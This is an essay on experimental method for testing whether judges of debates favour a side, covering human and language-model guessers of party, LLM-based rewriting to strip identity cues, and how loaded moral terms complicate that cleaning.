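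Gentzkow and colleagues also found a problem that can arise when training a program to guess sides. With so many possible phrases, one party will use some of them more often by chance, and a method that doesn't correct for this will count them as partisan. Such methods had made congressional language look no more partisan in recent years than in the past. To check for this problem, researchers can assign parties to speakers at random and run the analysis again, in which case the program should guess correctly about 50% of the time. An experimenter can do the same with cleaned debates, and should test the program only on debates it wasn't trained on.

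### Human guessers and AI guessers

People can miss clues that a program finds. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 American partisans wrote at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". Half of them were lying about their party. Another 746 partisans read a mix of these statements and earned a bonus for spotting the fakes. They did no better than chance, even with statements from their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. But a fairly simple statistical model was correct about 70% of the time.

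So a text may still contain traces of a debater's side even when human readers fail to guess it. Whether those traces matter depends on who will judge. A human judge's verdict depends on which side they believe a debater is on, and readers thought the fake Republicans sounded just as Republican as the real ones. This matters for AI debaters because everything they write about belonging to a group is an imitation. Some imitations are less convincing. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, readers recognised the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time.

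In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) used a similar test with live debates. They paired students who held the same view on an issue such as abortion or student debt. In an anonymous chat, one defended that view and the other pretended to hold the opposite one. At least three other students then read each debate, chose the better argument and guessed who was pretending, with a bonus for guessing correctly. They aimed to reduce hostility between opponents, but the method would suit a re-identification test because judges give separate answers about the argument and the person.

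It also shows why the comparison with bare positions is necessary. Of the 203 participants, 123 called themselves liberal and only 20 conservative. A judge who always accused whoever took the more conservative position would probably have done quite well without reading the debate.

AI guessers have a different weakness. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared how experts and language models labelled 9,830 news articles as left, centre or right. Both tended to place articles more positive about Donald Trump further to the right, but the models did so more strongly. The figures below compare articles fairly positive about Trump with articles fairly negative about him. A figure of 1 would mean a move of one category, such as from centre to right.

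| Labeller | Move to the right |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini, after training on the task | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |

The experts' figure narrowly missed statistical significance, and the articles, which were not written for the study, also differed in other ways. But all the labellers saw the same articles, so the untrained models seem to have relied more on this clue. An AI guesser might therefore identify a debater who criticises Trump in passing when most people wouldn't. If the judges will be people, the experimenter should use human guessers, or at least train the model on human guesses first. If the judge will be a language model, the guesser should be at least as capable.

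### Rewriting until the guesser fails

A model that predicts identity can also guide the removal of identity cues. An early version of this idea changed a neural network's representation of the text, not the text itself. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative. At the same time, they trained a second network to predict the author's race from the first network's internal representation of the tweet, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. The second network's final accuracy was 49.0%, where chance was 50%.

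When Elazar and Goldberg trained a fresh guesser of the same design on the finished representations, it was right 56.0% of the time, even though the removal had looked completely successful. On another task, detecting whether a tweet mentioned another user, the fresh guesser reached 63.1%. The first network had learned to make one particular guesser fail without removing all the information about race. Training the network against five guessers at once reduced the 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn to classify the tweets.

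Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, apply the same idea to the words themselves:

1. One language model reads a text, guesses personal traits of the author and gives its reasons.
2. Another model receives those guesses and rewrites the passages that gave the author away.
3. The first model guesses again from the new text, and the cycle continues until it fails or reaches a set number of rounds.

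This can catch clues that a program searching for names would miss. For example, one comment describes walking over to see the "left shark" live. It doesn't mention a place, but the shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there.

They tested the method on the comments of 426 Reddit users, with eight traits including age, sex, location and income:

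| Version of the comments | Traits guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Masked by a commercial tool from Microsoft | 66.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4, three rounds | 45.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4, five rounds | 41.6% |

The guesses made a large difference. GPT-4 hid less in five rounds of rewriting the comments without the guesses than in two rounds with them.

None of the eight traits was political, and party may be harder to hide than most of them. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could guess the right city 1.3% of the time and the right country 46.1% of the time. A broad category leaves more clues and is easier to guess by luck, and American party loyalty has only two main categories. Staab and colleagues also describe an author whose sex the guesser got right because the text was about shades of lipstick, even though the rewriting had removed every mention of it. They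 weren't sure whether such an author counts as anonymous. The same question applies to a debater whose position suggests a party, but a rewriter can't remove that position, as they could the lipstick, without changing the argument.

Using this method on debates without changes is risky because a debater's position can itself be a clue to identity. If a debater wants to abolish the estate tax, the guesser will cite that as evidence that the debater is a Republican, and the rewriter will respond by blurring the position or the arguments for it. To prevent this, the experimenter could give the guesser the positions and a list of the claims, and ask only for clues beyond those. The rewriting would stop once the guesser did no better with the transcript than with the positions and claims alone. A different guesser should then do the final check, given Elazar and Goldberg's result.

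### Words that are part of the case

Hiding a debater's side is not simple, because only some identity cues have neutral substitutes. "Death tax" has one, for example, and an argument for abolishing the tax loses little when "estate tax" replaces it.

In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (2020), Webson, Chen, Eickhoff and Pavlick tried to separate what political terms refer to (their denotation) from what they suggest (their connotation). Language models represent a word as a list of numbers that mixes the two, so Webson and colleagues trained a neural network to split the list into a part for each. "Estate tax" and "death tax" moved closer together in the denotation part and further apart in the connotation part.

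A rewriter could use this representation to search for a substitute that means the same thing but has weaker political associations. But two terms can be close in the representation and still make slightly different claims, so they aren't always interchangeable in an argument. For example, "tax relief" implies that the tax was a burden, while "tax breaks" implies that somebody is getting a favour. "Tax cuts" is probably the fairest replacement for both.

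Identity cues are harder to remove when the term that carries them also makes a claim the debater needs. Gentzkow and colleagues note that after a gunman killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, Democrats called it a "mass shooting" and Republicans called it "radical Islamic terrorism". The first term connects the attack to gun control and the second to national security. If a rewriter replaces both with "the attack", each side loses a claim about what caused the deaths and what might prevent more.

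The same happens in a debate about abortion. "Unborn child" refers to a fetus but also implies that it already has the moral standing of a child. "Reproductive freedom" implies that ending a pregnancy is a matter of personal liberty. A rewriter who replaces these terms with "fetus" and "access to abortion" may delete each side's main premise, because debaters often rely on the term to convey that premise instead of stating it. The new words may also not be accepted as neutral, since many opponents of abortion regard "fetus" as the other side's word.

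The rewriter can keep the premise by stating it, as in "the fetus, which has the same right to life as a child". That is better than losing it, but it draws attention to a claim that the debater had taken for granted, and some judges will now notice that they disagree with it. They may be reasoning better than before, but their verdicts have still changed for a reason other than the debater's identity.

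In the hardest case, the group's values are themselves the premise. The moral reframing experiments came close to this, since their appeals to an audience's values worked as arguments. Here is an invented example:

> We conservatives believe that the state should stay out of family life. The estate tax puts the state between parents and their children. So we should abolish it.

This argument asks conservatives to be consistent. It doesn't try to prove that their principle is right. A rewriter has three ways to treat the first sentence, and all of them change the argument:

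| Rewritten first sentence | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| (Deleted) | The conclusion no longer follows |
| "Some people believe that the state should stay out of family life." | Only those people have a reason to accept the conclusion |
| "The state should stay out of family life." | The debater now has to defend the principle to everyone |

Even skilled editing cannot remove the identity cue from this debate without changing the argument, because the appeal to conservatives is both. It is better to mark debates like this one in advance and report their results separately.

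### Can a description be separated from a judgment?

Whether a rewriter can always find a neutral word is an old question in moral philosophy. Words such as "cruel", "brave" and "exploit" seem to both describe an action and evaluate it. Bernard Williams called the concepts behind them "thick", in contrast to "thin" ones such as good and wrong, which evaluate without describing much.

R. M. Hare thought the description and the evaluation in a word could be separated, so that "brave" means roughly "willing to face danger" plus approval. The best argument for this view is that people can agree that a description fits and disagree about whether the trait is good. Two colleagues may agree that their manager is frugal, though one means it as praise and the other as a complaint. If the evaluation were part of the description, it would be hard to explain how they understand each other so easily.

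John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that what a word describes can't always be separated from the value judgment it expresses. Someone who learned the word "cruel" only from neutral facts, such as how much pain an action causes, couldn't predict what people will call cruel next. Surgery can cause great pain without being cruel, and a quiet remark at a funeral may be very cruel. The learner would also need to understand why people object to cruelty. If McDowell is right, no neutral description covers exactly the same actions as "cruel".

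Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in *From Thick to Thin* (2009) that a word's evaluation and description can still be separate. On their account, calling a distribution of wealth "just" means roughly that it is good because of some features of how it shares wealth, without specifying which, so nobody can tell which distributions are just without making a value judgment.

This seems to me a good answer to McDowell as a theory of meaning, but it doesn't help a rewriter, who can't put "good because of some features of how it shares things out" into a debate. Cleaning depends on whether people can identify the same cases without sharing the speaker's values. Both sides know what "unborn child" refers to, so a rewriter can use "fetus" and state the moral claim separately. People often can't agree on the cases in this way for "exploitation". In a debate about factory wages, replacing it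 with "low pay" would change the subject, because low pay isn't always exploitative. The rewriter should leave the word in, even if one party uses it far more than the other.

### What this does to the verdict gap

If judges still recognise the sides, the gap will miss much of their favouritism. Suppose all the judges are Republicans. Believing that A is on their side raises A's share of verdicts by 10 points, and believing that A is on the other side lowers it by 10. A's side is Republican, and judges guess as accurately as the guessers in the first table. On the originals, 96% guess correctly and 4% don't, so favouritism adds 9.6 − 0.4 = 9.2 points to A's share. On the cleaned transcripts, it still adds 8.6 − 1.4 = 7.2 points. In general,

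> favouritism removed = 2 × 10 points × (accuracy on originals − accuracy on cleaned)

which here is 20 × (0.96 − 0.86), or two points. The test finds two points of favouritism out of 9.2. Even if the judges saw nothing but the positions, they would guess correctly 78% of the time, and the gap due to favouritism would be only 3.6 points.

Lost premises have a different effect. They can produce a gap when judges have no loyalty to either side. If "unborn child" had won A six points by reminding judges of a moral claim, and the rewriter deletes that claim, the gap is six points and none of it is favouritism. The claim might also have put judges off, in which case deleting it helps A. These invented cases combine the two problems:

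| Case | Favouritism in the original verdicts | Favouritism that cleaning removes | Points A loses with its premises | Verdict gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges still recognise the sides | 9.2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Judges are impartial, but A loses a good premise | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Judges recognise the sides, and A loses a good premise | 9.2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Judges recognise the sides, and A loses an unpopular premise | 9.2 | 2 | −5 | −3 |

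Favouritism is larger than the gap in the first case and smaller in the second, so the gap is neither an upper nor a lower bound on favouritism. In the last case, the gap has the wrong sign.

Choosing other questions can reduce the first problem. Positions on whether a town should allow taller buildings probably reveal less about party than positions on the estate tax, so removing identity cues is more likely to hide each debater's political side. The version with the opposite side's cues also helps, because it is meant to change the judges' guesses rather than prevent them.

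### Several strengths of cleaning

Removing more clues usually removes more meaning, so no single amount of cleaning is correct. In experiments by Staab and colleagues, people rated how well rewritten texts kept their original meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three, while readability stayed between 0.86 and 0.90. A heavily cleaned text can therefore lose a good deal of its content and still read well, so an experimenter who checks only readability won't notice the loss.

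It is more informative to clean each debate to several strengths and report all the results. These invented figures continue the example with Republican judges, but the debates now also contain loaded moral terms and appeals to a group's values:

| Strength of cleaning | Side guessed correctly | Claims intact | Verdict gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 96% | 100% | |
| Source labels removed | 91% | 99% | 1.0 points |
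| Partisan markers also replaced | 88% | 97% | 1.6 points |
| In-group language also removed | 86% | 95% | 2.0 points |
| Moral terms and appeals to values also rewritten | 83% | 70% | 8.6 points |

Over the first three steps, the gap grows by 0.2 points for each percentage point that guessing accuracy falls, and almost all the claims remain. At that rate, the last step should add 0.6 points, but it adds 6.6 and removes a quarter of the claims. The extra six points probably come from the lost claims.

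They could also come from unusually powerful cues, if judges respond more strongly to "unborn child" as a sign of loyalty than to any party name. Another version would help to decide, using the neutral terms but stating each missing claim outright, such as that the fetus has the same right to life as a child. If the gap falls back to about 2.6 points, the larger gap came from the missing claims. If it stays near 8.6, the judges were probably responding to the words themselves, though some may have disliked seeing the claim spelled out.

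An AI judge can read every version many times, so it can reveal steps of half a point. Human judges can't realistically do this, because narrowing the margin of error to one point would take about 19,000 of them per version instead of 770. With human judges, it makes more sense to test only a light and a heavy cleaning, since 770 per version would probably be enough to notice a jump like the one in the last row. The experimenter should choose the cleaning strengths before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise, they could report only the 8.6 to make judges look biased, or only the 1.0 to make them look fair.
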